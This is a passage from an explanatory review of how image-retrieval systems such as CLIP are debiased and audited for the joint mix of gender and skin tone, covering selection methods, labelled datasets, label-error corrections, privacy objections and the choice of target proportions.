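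Kong and colleagues retrieved 100 images per occupation and measured the difference between the two groups' counts as a fraction of the page. They also counted how many of the 100 images belonged to the occupation in the query:

| Method | Gender gap | Images from the right job | Skin-tone gap | Images from the right job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unmodified | 0.36 | 46 | 0.50 | 46 |
| PBM, groups guessed from text prompts | 0.04 | 43 | 0.26 | 36 |
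| PBM, groups guessed by a trained classifier | 0.12 | 42 | 0.10 | 38 |
| PBM, human labels | 0.00 | 42 | 0.00 | 41 |

With human labels, PBM reached exact equality between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people on the same images where QS-balanced stopped at 17%. The pool therefore held enough darker-skinned people for an even split, although an average occupation has only about ten among its own 100 images. The rest must have come from other occupations, unless most of the page showed people with no skin-tone label. If unlabelled images were as common on these pages as in the pool, each page had about 31 darker-skinned people, at least two thirds of them from other occupations. The number of images from the right occupation fell only slightly because unmodified CLIP already filled more than half of each page with images from other occupations.

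Each of these runs balanced one attribute and let the similarity scores determine the other, so an evenly split page could still have no darker-skinned women. Sorting images into four piles, one for each combination of gender and skin tone, and taking one image from each pile in every round would set the joint mix. However, the software would have to classify both attributes correctly. The trained classifier recognised 88% of women in one dataset and 84% of darker-skinned people in the other. If the errors were independent, the software would put about 74% of darker-skinned women in the right pile, compared with 90% of lighter-skinned men.

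Kong and colleagues acknowledge that PBM needs enough images of each group, and that equal representation can be unfair to the people who supply the images, since two equally relevant images may have different chances of appearing. Dash re-ranked Google results for ten occupations by relevance and predicted gender, which also leaves skin tone to chance.

### Quotas for attributes and quotas for subgroups

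PBM in effect sets a quota for each side of one attribute. A natural next step is to set quotas for both gender and skin tone, such as at least 25 women and at least 25 darker-skinned people on a page of 50. However, different combinations of gender and skin tone can give the same totals. Replacing a lighter-skinned woman and a darker-skinned man with a darker-skinned woman and a lighter-skinned man changes neither total, so the choice between the two pairs depends on the ranking scores.

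The outcome can depend on very small differences. Suppose every lighter-skinned man in a large pool scores 0.30, and every lighter-skinned woman and darker-skinned man scores 0.28:

| Score of darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned woman + lighter-skinned man | Lighter-skinned woman + darker-skinned man | Darker-skinned women on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0 |

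Lowering one subgroup's score by 0.02 moves the page from one extreme to the other, yet the page meets both quotas throughout. Real scores vary within each subgroup, so actual pages would fall somewhere in between. In general, attribute quotas exclude darker-skinned women when the ranking penalises them by more than the sum of the penalties for women and for darker skin.

This helps to explain why Mehrotra and colleagues found that separate minimums can't fully correct a biased selection. In their basic model the penalties multiply, so if each is 20%, a person in both groups keeps 64% of their true value. That is a combined penalty of 36%, less than the 40% the two would add up to. By the swap rule, if the subgroups are equal in size and value, selecting with separate minimums would then include too many people from the intersection and leave out better candidates who belong to just one of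 the groups. With a combined penalty above 40%, it would include too few people from the intersection. Mehrotra and colleagues show that the problem also arises when the penalties don't multiply, so it doesn't depend on the direction of the error.

Setting a minimum for each subgroup rules out the swap. Mehrotra and colleagues recommend minimums nearly proportional to each subgroup's size among the candidates. This suits hiring, where the candidates are given, but in image search it would reproduce the pool's shortages in the results. With the occupation images as the pool, a proportional minimum would require about three darker-skinned women among 50 labelled people. Most occupations don't have enough images of darker-skinned women to fill an equal quota of 12, so someone would have to decide whether to use images from other occupations, add new ones or accept a smaller number.

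### Changing the model instead of the selection

Many debiasing methods change the embeddings rather than the selection step. CLIP-clip, for example, deletes the dimensions of CLIP's embeddings that carry the most information about gender or skin tone. Kong and colleagues explain why this can't produce a balanced page by itself. If an image's score is unrelated to the person's gender, the top results are like a random draw with respect to gender, so they reproduce the mix in the pool.

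Their figures for the occupation images fit this explanation. Deleting dimensions related to skin tone reduced the gap between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people from 0.50 to 0.41, while random selection from each occupation's images gave a gap of 0.42.

Lazzaro, Cinà and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in vision-language text-to-image retrieval*, tested how the pool affects results by searching databases with different mixes of groups. They found that unfair results came from both the models and imbalance in the databases. The models included two debiased versions of CLIP, one trained to reduce gender bias and the other racial bias, so neither targeted the combination of the two. FairLess, their algorithm, is an attack that worsens bias by adding manipulated images to the database, and it also worked on debiased models.

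In their review of earlier work, Lazzaro and colleagues point to a much simpler method that Ali and colleagues used as a baseline. It replaces "a photo of a doctor" with one query for each group, such as a male doctor and a female doctor, and merges the results. It did better than several of the more elaborate methods, and it extends easily to the joint mix because four queries can name the four subgroups.

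How well that would work depends on how accurately the model matches words for skin tone to images. The prompt version of PBM is a fair test because it also adds such words to the query. It recognised 98% of men and 97% of women, but only 88% of lighter-skinned and 81% of darker-skinned people, so words for gender are evidently more reliable than words for skin tone.

### Skin-tone diversification at Pinterest

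Research on deployed systems is scarce. *Representation Online Matters* (2023) describes how Pinterest, a site where people search for and save pictures, diversified skin tones in its search results, its recommendations of related products and the home feed for new users. The paper presents the system as the first of its kind in production, as far as its authors know.

The system uses a skin-tone signal that software derives from each picture. That signal doesn't distinguish darker-skinned women from darker-skinned men, so a page showing both men and women could gain darker-skinned people and still show very few darker-skinned women. Skin tone alone is enough on other pages. If someone searches for women's dresses and nearly everyone pictured is a woman, the share of darker-skinned people on the page nearly equals the share of darker-skinned women. Single-attribute diversification is therefore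 better suited to much of fashion search than to a query such as "doctor".

### When correcting one attribute shifts another

Methods that balance one attribute can also make another less balanced. The most systematic evidence comes from image generators. In *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) used 26 occupation prompts and corrected eight attributes, including gender, age, ethnicity and clothing, one at a time. The targeted attribute usually improved, but in over 29% of cases the correction made other attributes less balanced.

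They then built BiasConnect, a tool that predicts such side effects. To find out what balancing ethnicity would do to gender in pictures of athletes, it generates 48 images from the plain prompt and 48 for each ethnicity named in the prompt. A vision model labels the gender of the person in every image. The tool pools the images that name an ethnicity, with each ethnicity equally represented, and compares their gender split with that of the plain prompt:

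$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{gender imbalance before} - \text{gender imbalance after}$$

Imbalance is 0 when a set matches the target mix, here an even split, and 1 when the set is completely one-sided. A negative result means that correcting the ethnicity balance would worsen the gender balance. The result for athletes was −0.40, because the pictures of South Asian athletes were mostly of men. Going from an even gender split to 70–30 would give the same result.

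Side effects can also be helpful. For librarians, varying the clothing made the range of emotions more even (+0.31), since the model drew informally dressed librarians as happier. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with what happened when Shukla and colleagues applied an existing correction method. However, randomly changing 5% of the vision model's answers, to mimic labelling mistakes, changed the sensitivity scores by 10%.

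The user says how much each attribute matters, and a companion algorithm, InterMit, uses the predictions to pick the next correction that should help most overall. InterMit left less imbalance than the existing method (0.33 against 0.52) and often needed fewer corrections than there were attributes to fix.

Shukla and colleagues call these effects intersectional, but their scores use only the totals for each attribute. If a generator drew every South Asian athlete as a man and every White athlete as a woman, in equal numbers, BiasConnect would report no harm to gender or ethnicity.

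The same kind of side effect can occur in image search, and its size depends on who appears in the candidate images. In the occupation images, women make up 36% of the darker-skinned people and 43% of the lighter-skinned people. If a method chose equal numbers of darker- and lighter-skinned people but otherwise picked at random from these images, the share of women would fall from 42% to 39%. This drop is small, but it would worsen the imbalance on pages that already show too few women.

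## What cannot be measured without skin-tone labels

Celis and Keswani could count darker-skinned women in the occupation results because crowd workers had labelled those images for both gender and skin tone. They also tested their methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with gender labels but no skin-tone labels. There they could report the effect on gender balance, but not on skin-tone balance or on the two jointly.

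### Gender results on CelebA

TensorFlow, a machine-learning library that distributes CelebA, lists 202,599 images of 10,177 people, each with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Celis and Keswani used 37 of the attributes, such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses", as queries. They trained a classifier on 90% of the collection to score how well an image matches each query, then searched the other 19,962 images. These are the averages for pages of 50:

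| Method | Anti-stereotypical gender | Results with the queried attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Query score alone | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| DET | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| MMR | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| MMR-balanced | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| QS-balanced | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Control set alone | 0.49 | 0.22 |

QS-balanced nearly tripled the anti-stereotypical share and lost five percentage points of accuracy. That share still stayed well below half, partly because many of the attributes, such as "bald" and "wearing necklace", belong mostly to one gender. The change was larger on more neutral queries such as "receding hairline", where the share of women rose from 12% to 38%.

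These figures barely limit the possible mix of gender and skin tone. When gender is known and skin tone isn't, the share of darker-skinned women can be anything from zero to the share of women. For "smiling", the query score alone returned 50 women, so anywhere from none to all of the people on the page could have been darker-skinned women. QS-balanced returned about two thirds women, so the share of darker-skinned women could have been anything from zero to about two thirds. Their number could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. The control sets don't help either, because for CelebA the researchers balanced them only on the "Male" attribute.

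The mix of the whole collection wouldn't be enough to work out the mix on a page of results. If 5% of the 19,962 images showed darker-skinned women, there would be about 1,000 such images, but a page of 50 could still have none.

### The "pale skin" tag

CelebA's only skin-tone attribute is a yes-or-no tag called "Pale_Skin", which is a poor substitute for a skin-tone label because so few people have it. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, examined 10,136 CelebA faces and found the tag on only 492, or 5%. In the occupation images, 84% of the people with skin-tone labels were lighter-skinned. Unless CelebA's mix of skin tones is very different, most of its lighter-skinned people don't have the tag, so a missing tag doesn't indicate darker skin.

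Even a perfectly accurate tag would barely narrow the range. About 56% of those 10,136 faces were women's, so darker-skinned women could make up at most about 56% of the total. If every pale face belonged to a woman, that maximum would fall to 51%.

CelebA's "pale skin" tag is also unreliable. When two annotators independently labelled 1,000 CelebA images, they disagreed about pale skin on 237 of them and about "male" on only 23. Wu and colleagues then checked the dataset's own labels, using 5,068 pairs of images that show the same photograph twice. In 318 pairs, at least one copy was tagged "pale skin", and in 144 of those (45%) only one copy had the tag. Copies of a photograph can differ in brightness, which may explain some of the conflicts. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025), which sorted CelebA's attributes into subjective and non-subjective ones, also found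 that "pale skin" was the only non-subjective attribute on which human agreement was clearly lower than expected.

### What the common datasets label

Researchers often test whatever attributes a dataset happens to include. Ali and colleagues, for example, describe their use of perceived gender and race as "an artifact of the available datasets". The table shows what is available, with many of the sizes taken from *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023):

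| Collection | Size | Gender | Skin tone | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google occupation images, 2013 | about 4,500 images analysed | Yes | No | No |
| Google occupation images, 2019 | 9,600 images | Yes | Fitzpatrick | No |
| CelebA | 202,599 images | Yes | "Pale skin" only | No |
| UTKFace | over 20,000 images | Yes | No | Yes |
| FairFace | 108,000 images | Yes | No | Yes |
| MIAP (part of Open Images) | 100,000 images | Yes | No | No |
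| COCO, with later annotations | 16,000 images, 28,000 people | Yes | Fitzpatrick | No |
| BDD100K, with later annotations | 2,200 images, 16,000 people | No | Yes | No |
| FACET | 32,000 images, 50,000 people | Yes | Monk | No |
| FHIBE | 10,318 images, 1,981 people | Pronouns | Fitzpatrick | Ancestry |

The largest collections here have no proper skin-tone labels, while BDD100K, a set of street scenes, labels pedestrians by skin tone but not by gender. Its share of darker-skinned women could therefore be anything from zero to its share of darker-skinned people.

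COCO and FACET are the most useful datasets for testing image retrieval on the joint mix of gender and skin tone. Schumann and colleagues note that the COCO labels came from Mechanical Turk workers, three per image. Meta's FACET covers 52 categories of people, including doctors, guitarists and hairdressers. Three trained annotators each chose at least two neighbouring Monk tones for every person, and the dataset records how often they chose each tone. This preserves the uncertainty but leaves auditors to decide how to sort people into two skin-tone groups. If the annotators all chose tones 5 and 6 for someone, that person falls on both sides of a line between those tones. Meta allows FACET to be used only for evaluation, so nobody may train a skin-tone classifier on its labels.

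FHIBE is a newer dataset from Sony AI, which Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) describe in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. Its participants come from 81 countries and areas, and they reported their own pronouns, ancestry and skin type. They gave informed consent and can withdraw their pictures at any time without losing their payment. Users of the dataset may not try to identify them. Only four of the 27 other datasets that Xiang and colleagues compared with FHIBE mention consent from the people pictured. MMLAB, the research group that released CelebA, states in *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* that the images all came from the internet and that it does not own them. It permits their use only for non-commercial research.

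Labelled datasets can show how a retrieval model ranks a known pool of people, but not who appears when the same model searches a different pool. Comparisons between groups can also change from one dataset to another. Xiang and colleagues found that software for detecting people was more accurate for darker-skinned people on FHIBE but more accurate for lighter-skinned people on FACET. For one of the detectors, they traced the differences largely to how much of each body was visible. That was a test of detection, but poses and cropping could affect retrieval scores too.

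### Race as a stand-in

Gustafson and colleagues warn against treating skin tone as a proxy for race, and using the race labels in UTKFace and FairFace as a proxy for skin tone is no safer.

The UTKFace results of Oesterling and colleagues show how much it leaves open. Suppose, generously, that every Black woman in the collection is darker-skinned and every White woman is lighter-skinned. The Asian, Indian and "Others" categories could go either way. In this test, "Others" even had to stand for two of FairFace's categories, Middle Eastern and Latino, which include people with a wide range of skin tones. The possible shares of darker-skinned women are then:

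| Method | Women | Black women | Asian, Indian and other women | Possible share of darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 32.2% | 6.6% | 8.4% | 6.6% to 15.0% |
| MOPR, linear | 50.0% | 9.8% | 28.0% | 9.8% to 37.8% |

The race labels narrow the range considerably for plain retrieval, but less once the page is racially balanced, because more of the women belong to categories with mixed skin tones. The two ranges also overlap. Darker-skinned women probably became more common, since the numbers of Black, Asian, Indian and other women all rose, but the method might have favoured lighter-skinned people within those categories.

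Xiang and colleagues offer some evidence that race and skin tone carry different information. In their tests of vision software, accuracy gaps were much larger between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by only one. Part of that increase is expected, because smaller and more numerous groups produce more extreme scores by chance.

### What prediction errors do to a small group

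Software can predict the missing labels. *AI-Face* (2024), a dataset of AI-generated faces, uses labels for apparent skin tone, partly because these may be less biased than labels from a race classifier. But a classifier that is right nine times out of ten overall can still mislabel much of a small subgroup.

Suppose 5% of the people in a set of results are darker-skinned women and 37% are lighter-skinned women, close to the shares in the occupation images. Software labels gender perfectly but gets skin tone wrong for 10% of people in each group. It correctly labels 90% of the darker-skinned women, which is 4.5% of the results. It also labels 10% of the lighter-skinned women as darker-skinned, which adds another 3.7%. The measured share is

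$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 37\% = 8.2\%$$

This is nearly two thirds too high, and 45% of the women labelled darker-skinned are in fact lighter-skinned. The errors don't cancel out, because there are so many more lighter-skinned women to mislabel.

The software is least reliable on pages with no darker-skinned women. If a page of 50 results has 21 women, all lighter-skinned, the software will report two darker-skinned women on average. It will report at least one on about nine in ten such pages, so an auditor who relied on it would miss most of the pages that have none.

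The same errors make improvements look smaller. If a selection method raised the true share from 5% to 8% without changing the share of women, the measured share would rise from 8.2% to 10.6%, so a 60% increase would be measured as 29%.

Gender predictions also have errors, which can differ by gender. Xiang and colleagues asked CLIP to match FHIBE photographs to gendered or neutral descriptions. It chose a neutral one for 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of those who use "she". If an auditor dropped everyone with a neutral label and the remaining labels were all correct, a page with equal numbers of men and women would appear to be two thirds women. CLIP also made more mistakes about people whose hairstyles didn't fit the stereotype for their gender.

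### Selecting images by predicted labels

Celis and Keswani tested predicted labels with their AUTOLABEL method, which sorts images by predicted gender and takes the same number of best matches from each group. On the occupation images, where the classifier had a 30% error rate, the anti-stereotypical share reached only 0.36, compared with 0.35 using the query score alone.

A short calculation shows why the method achieved so little. Suppose 35% of the good matches show women, and the software mislabels 30% of each gender. Only 56% of the pictures labeled female then show women, as do 19% of those labeled male. Taking equal numbers from each group gives about 37% women. With an error rate of 5%, the same procedure would give 47%.

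On CelebA the classifier was 95% accurate, and AUTOLABEL reached an anti-stereotypical share of 0.50. Accuracy on the query fell to 0.80, from 0.93 with the query score alone. This loss comes more from the quota than from the labels. Everyone tagged "mustache" in the collection is a man, so on a page that is half women, at least half the results don't match the query. The 0.50 is a little suspicious because the reported standard deviation is zero. With 5% errors, a page of 50 should contain two or three mislabelled people, and the split should vary slightly between queries. The figures may be heavily rounded, or the scoring may have used the predicted labels.

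AUTOLABEL-RWD, a variant of the method, rewarded pages for including both predicted genders but didn't require equal numbers. Its anti-stereotypical share on CelebA was only 0.07, so an accurate classifier is not enough if the selection rule makes little use of its predictions.

Predicted labels can also make a method look better than it is. PBM selects people in pairs, one from each predicted skin-tone group, so the gap between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people is always about zero by its own labels. When Kong and colleagues scored the pages, they found real gaps. The largest, 0.31, occurred with one way of using CLIP's text embeddings to predict skin tone. An auditor who checked the pages with the same predicted labels would have missed these gaps.

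Oesterling and colleagues had to predict race and age for CelebA and the occupation images, using simple classifiers trained on FairFace. MOPR brought its worst-case gap close to zero on UTKFace, which has race labels, but gaps remained on the other two collections. The researchers suggest that the predicted labels may be the cause, which is plausible but hard to confirm. MOPR chooses images by the labels it is given, so it can balance those labels even if some are wrong. Wrong labels could leave too few images with a particular predicted label, but so could a real shortage of people from that group. Even with a gap of zero, the pages could have been unbalanced, because the gap was measured using the predicted labels.

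### Correcting for the errors

If the error rates are known, it is possible to work backwards from the measured share to the true one. Let *w* be the share of women, *a* the proportion of darker-skinned women whom the software labels lighter-skinned, and *b* the proportion of lighter-skinned women whom it labels darker-skinned. Then

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{measured share} - b\,w}{1-a-b}$$

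In the example, this gives (0.082 − 0.1 × 0.42) / 0.8 = 0.05, the correct answer. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction is sensitive to the error rates. If the auditor assumed that the software mislabelled 10% of lighter-skinned women and the true rate was 12%, the estimate would be 5.9% instead of 5%. Error rates measured on one collection may not apply to another with different lighting, cameras or people. The formula is also unsuitable for single pages. If the software found one darker-skinned woman among 50 people, 21 of them women, the estimated share would be about minus 3%.

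When labels are uncertain, choosing images is harder than estimating a total. *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes*, the source of the exact counts for the occupation images, proposed FairExpec, a method for choosing images using probabilities instead of firm labels. Ten images that each have a 70% chance of showing a woman count as seven women, and the method searches for the best-matching set whose expected counts meet the target.

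Kong and colleagues adapted FairExpec to CLIP and tested it on the same images. It left a skin-tone gap of 0.28, compared with 0.10 for PBM with a trained classifier, even though PBM treats the classifier's labels as correct. They give two reasons. FairExpec assumes that errors on different images are independent, but these images came from the same searches. It also needs reliable probabilities, and a classifier trained on other photographs may be confidently wrong. The developers of a rival method made this comparison, so it shows only that the correction can fail in practice.

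### Labelling a sample by hand

For many studies the simplest solution is to have people label the results. Measuring skin tone on CelebA would require labels only for the returned images, not all 202,599. With 37 queries and 50 results each, each method returned at most 1,850 images. Celis and Keswani had already paid for labels on 9,600 occupation images, so they could have had the CelebA results labeled too and measured gender and skin tone jointly.

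A sample can also describe a whole collection. If 5% of the images in a large collection show darker-skinned women, a random sample of 500 gives an estimate with a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. Software can reduce this. In the earlier example, it labels 8.2% of people as darker-skinned women. The hand-labelled sample would show that about 55% of those labels are right, and that about 0.5% of everyone else is a darker-skinned woman whom the software missed. Combining the two gives

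$$8.2\% \times 0.55 + 91.8\% \times 0.005 \approx 5\%$$

and the margin of error falls to about 1.4 points. Because the sample comes from the same collection, nobody has to assume that error rates from elsewhere still apply. The human labels have errors too, of course, and neither calculation accounts for them.

People could also judge the page as a whole. Celis and Keswani suggest that human evaluators could rate the visible diversity of the results, and prefer this to predicted labels. Oesterling and colleagues mention research in which people decided whether one set of images was more diverse than another. Such judgements can take in things that no label covers, such as clothing and setting. However, a page of lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men might well look diverse to someone asked a general question, even though it has no darker-skinned women. Asking how many darker-skinned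 women appear would avoid this problem, but that amounts to labelling the images.

### Methods that work without labels

QS-balanced chooses images without using labels, but labels are needed to check whether it worked. Celis and Keswani acknowledge this as an important weakness, but argue that because the method doesn't use labels, its performance should extend to larger, unlabeled datasets.

Their own experiments give reasons for doubt. The control sets they used for the occupation images performed poorly on CelebA, which they could tell only because CelebA has gender labels, and they had to build new ones. On the occupation images, control sets with balanced skin tones still produced pages on which only 17% of the people were darker-skinned. Without labels, someone could easily have looked at the control photographs and assumed the results were balanced too.

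The same applies to Ali and colleagues' simple baseline, which runs one query per gender and merges the results. Skin tone can be added to the queries without labels, but labels are needed to check whether the pictures match the words.

### The privacy objection and the reply

Dataset creators sometimes leave out labels deliberately. Xiang and colleagues set out several objections to guessing people's race or gender from photographs. The guesses can reinforce stereotypes, wrong ones can hurt the people concerned, and errors undermine research that relies on the guesses. People in scraped photographs usually never agreed to appear in a dataset, let alone to have sensitive characteristics recorded. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restrict the use of such data. Collecting more pictures of a marginalized group also risks exposing its members to more surveillance.

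They reply that the practical alternative may be not to check for bias at all. They list the options for testing a model: public datasets with legal or ethical risks, small datasets collected with consent, private data that outsiders can't inspect, withdrawn datasets that still circulate, or not testing at all.

FHIBE is meant to improve on these options, but collecting data with consent is expensive. Sony AI paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images and kept 10,318 of them. Quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost about $450,000 more. That is roughly $74 per image kept, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the dataset. Paying people fairly also seems to have attracted some fraud. After removing thousands of suspicious images, the team checked 400 of the remaining participants, found pictures of 14 of them online, and excluded those as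 well.

A dataset of people who gave consent can't show who appears in Google's results, because the people in those results have not been asked for consent. An audit of live search must either label strangers' appearance or leave the joint mix of gender and skin tone unknown.

The objections are strongest against permanent labels attached to identifiable people, and CelebA already groups its photographs by person. They are weaker against counting how many people on a public page look like darker-skinned women, because this doesn't involve deciding anyone's identity or keeping a record of each person. Xiang and colleagues similarly published totals for disability and pregnancy in FHIBE without releasing the individual answers. An auditor could do the same with skin tone by publishing only the subgroup counts for each query, but other researchers could not then check the labels against the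 photographs.

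## Which joint proportions to aim for

An audit may find that 6% of the people on a page are darker-skinned women, but whether that is too few depends on the target. Researchers have compared results with the general population, the people who do the job, the candidate pool, and an equal split among subgroups. Others want results that deliberately go against the stereotype. These targets can require very different proportions, and the statistics needed to set them for gender and skin tone together are often missing.

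### The case for each target

PBM and the UTKFace test of MOPR both aimed for equal shares, a target that needs no outside statistics. The argument for equal shares is that a page of results suggests who belongs. Rohrbach and colleagues use the term "absolute underrepresentation" for political search results in which women make up less than half of the people. They argue that such results wrongly present women as a minority and politics as a man's world.

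The population's proportions are a natural target for queries about parliaments, because many political scientists think a legislature should resemble its citizens. They also suit queries with no obvious workforce. Gleason and colleagues compared the gender balance in their search results with the US Census because most of their queries, such as "tuxedo" and "stretching", did not name an occupation.

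Studies of occupations usually compare search results with the people who do the job. Kay and colleagues did this, as did Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018). The argument for this target is accuracy, since people who search for "electrician" may form an idea of who electricians are from the results. Oesterling and colleagues similarly see the harm in results that fail to "accurately reflect the true diversity and proportions present in reality". But a workforce target reproduces the effects of whatever kept people out of the job. For example, a target based on General Motors' workforce before 1964 would have included no Black women.

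Matching the candidate pool gives every image the same chance of appearing, which is fair to the people who supply them. It is the weakest target for viewers, because the pool depends on who took and uploaded photographs. For the 2019 occupation images, this target would include about three darker-skinned women among 50 people.

Deliberately showing counter-stereotypical images departs furthest from the status quo. The University of Washington describes a catalogue that Getty Images created in 2014 to counter pictures of working mothers as frazzled caregivers. Celis and Keswani counted anti-stereotypical images with a similar aim.

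This target requires knowing the stereotype, which can depend on the combination of race and gender. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) reports four experiments in which more than 1,100 white and Black participants estimated how many people in each of four groups society sees as having the traits of a scientist. White men received the highest estimates in all four experiments, while Black men and Black women received similar estimates. An audit that codes "scientist" by gender alone counts a Black man as a stereotypical result, although these participants thought society was less likely to see a Black man than a white man as having a scientist's traits.

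Stereotypes also change, so anyone aiming for counter-stereotypical results would have to update the list of stereotypes periodically. According to Mother Jones' *It's True* (2025), 99% of children asked to draw a scientist in the 1970s drew a man, but within the past decade more than half of girls have drawn a woman.

### Three targets for one job

The US House of Representatives makes a convenient example because its membership is public. In the 118th Congress (2023–2025), 29% of its members were women and 26% were nonwhite, according to Rohrbach and colleagues. The corresponding figures for the US population were 50.5% and 41.1%. This is what three of the targets would mean for a page of 50 people, if gender and race were independent in the House and in the population:

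| Target | Nonwhite women | White women | Nonwhite men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 12–13 | 12–13 | 12–13 | 12–13 |
| US population | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Members of the House | 4 | 11 | 9 | 26 |

A page with eight nonwhite women has twice as many as the membership target requires and too few for the other two.

Assuming that gender and race are independent is reasonable for the population, since women are about half of most racial groups, but it is much riskier for a single job. In the House, for example, the separate totals for gender and race are compatible with any share of nonwhite women from zero to 13 in 50 members. It is easy to find the actual share by counting the members, but most occupations have no public list of names.

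The standard source for occupations is an annual table from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, "Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic ...". It has separate columns for the percentages of women and of Black, Asian and Hispanic workers, so it can't show how many workers in an occupation are Black women. The Census Bureau's Equal Employment Opportunity tabulation does cross sex with race for detailed occupations, but it comes out much less often, and its estimates for a small group in a small occupation are based on few survey responses.

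### Why race figures don't give a skin-tone target

Even a perfect joint table of gender and race would not give a target for darker-skinned women. To convert it, one would have to know how skin tone varies within each racial group:

$$\text{darker-skinned share} = \sum_r (\text{share of group } r) \times (\text{proportion of group } r \text{ who are darker-skinned})$$

Labour statistics supply the first factor but not the second, which leaves a lot of uncertainty. In the census figures that Gleason and colleagues use, Black people are 13.6% of the United States population and non-Hispanic White people are 58.9%. Even if every Black person were darker-skinned and every non-Hispanic White person lighter-skinned, the darker-skinned share could be anywhere from 13.6% to 41.1%, depending on the skin tones of Hispanic, Asian and other people. A page of 50 that matched the population would therefore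 have between 7 and 21 darker-skinned people, including between 3 and 10 darker-skinned women.

The target proportions also depend on the cutoff between lighter and darker skin. A survey that measured skin tone in each occupation would solve the problem if it used the same scale and cutoff as the image labels.

Gleason and colleagues lacked a population figure for skin tone, so they used the midpoint of the Monk scale, 5.5. This is closer to an equal-shares target than to a population one, because 5.5 is the average when all ten tones are equally common. Their finding that results skew light is therefore relative to an even spread of tones, which the US population may not have either.

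### Metaxa's study of occupations

For *An Image of Society* (2021), Danaë Metaxa and colleagues compared the gender and race of people in Google's image results for occupations with those of the 2020 workforce. In an occupation where half the workers are women, 42% of the people in the images would be women. In one where 22% of workers are people of color, people of color would make up 16% of those pictured.

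These are separate totals, so they can't show how many women of color appeared, but they do suggest how two moderate shortfalls could combine. If an occupation had both of these shares, and gender and race were independent in both its workforce and its images, women of color would be 11% of its workers but 6.7% of the people in its images. They would be 39% below their share of the workforce, compared with 16% for women and 27% for people of color.

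In a second study, Metaxa and colleagues showed people results with different proportions of women and people of color. Both proportions, along with participants' own race and gender, affected how participants saw the occupation and whether they felt they would belong in it. According to Gleason and colleagues, the mix changed people's interest in the job, how inclusive they thought it was, and whether they expected to feel valued there. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Danaë Metaxa* (2021), Metaxa said that women and people of color tend to feel shut out when search results show too few people like them.

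A page that accurately reflects a job with few women of color might still make them feel they don't belong and put them off applying, which is a reason to aim above their share of the workforce. How far above is harder to say. The reactions studied were to one set of images, and feeling discouraged by a page is not the same as changing careers.

### What viewers conclude from a page

Rohrbach and colleagues' experiments suggest that showing equal shares of women and men may mislead people only slightly about jobs that are in fact unequal. The researchers showed 607 people in the United States and Britain a mock Google page for their lower house of parliament, for at least 20 seconds. The page had either about as many women as men or one woman to nine men. On average, people who saw the lopsided page then guessed the share of women 10.9 percentage points too low, while those who saw the even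 page were off by only 0.09 points, although women held far fewer than half the seats in both chambers. Those who saw the even page had begun with fairly accurate estimates, and it raised these only a little.

Their next experiment bears more directly on joint balance. They randomly assigned 781 Americans to a balanced page, one with few women, one with few nonwhite politicians, or one with few of either. Compared with the balanced page:

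- The page with few women lowered the estimated share of women in the House by 11.5 points.
- The page with few nonwhite politicians lowered the estimated share of nonwhite members by 10.6 points.
- The page with few of either lowered the two estimates by 9.5 and 12.5 points.

All three lopsided pages also lowered people's estimates of the share of nonwhite women, but only the page with few women and few nonwhite politicians led them to guess significantly below the true share.

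So viewers seem to draw conclusions about a subgroup from the totals for gender and race. But none of the four pages combined balanced totals with an absence of nonwhite women, so the study did not test whether viewers would notice that absence or form a false belief because of it.

People who gave lower estimates also rated women's chances of winning elections slightly lower. In the first experiment, the pages' indirect effect on these ratings, through the estimates, was 0.17 points on a scale from −5 to +5. The evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence that the pages changed the estimates, because the researchers randomly assigned the pages people saw but not their beliefs about parliament.

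Other experiments also found that the mix of people in pictures matters, though they used different material. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024) showed some participants *Vogue* covers with equal numbers of White, Black, Asian and Latinx models, others covers with mostly White models, and a third group no pictures. The inclusive covers reduced bias. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), pictures from the image generator SDXL increased bias on all but one question. Telling participants that AI had made the pictures made no difference, so a disclaimer may not make up for a skewed page.

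Pictures may also shape beliefs more than words do. In a nationally representative experiment reported in *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), people who googled images of occupations ended up with more gender-biased beliefs than people who googled written descriptions.

User satisfaction is a poor guide to the right target. Gleason and colleagues note that people consistently rate results as better when the people in them fit gender stereotypes. A search engine that chose its mix by asking users what they liked could therefore reinforce those stereotypes.

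### Do subgroup counts miss the point?

Crenshaw's argument was specifically about the situation of Black women, whereas scores such as entropy treat all combinations of gender and skin tone alike. Critics can fairly say that these scores leave out the history that makes one group's absence worse than another's.

The scores treat subgroups symmetrically, but the counts don't, so an auditor can report each subgroup separately or set a stricter minimum for some than for others. The reference distribution in MPR can also be uneven, though any choice of proportions, equal or unequal, needs justification. Oesterling and colleagues partly accept the criticism, saying that the right reference depends on context and culture and that MPR may not match how people perceive representation.

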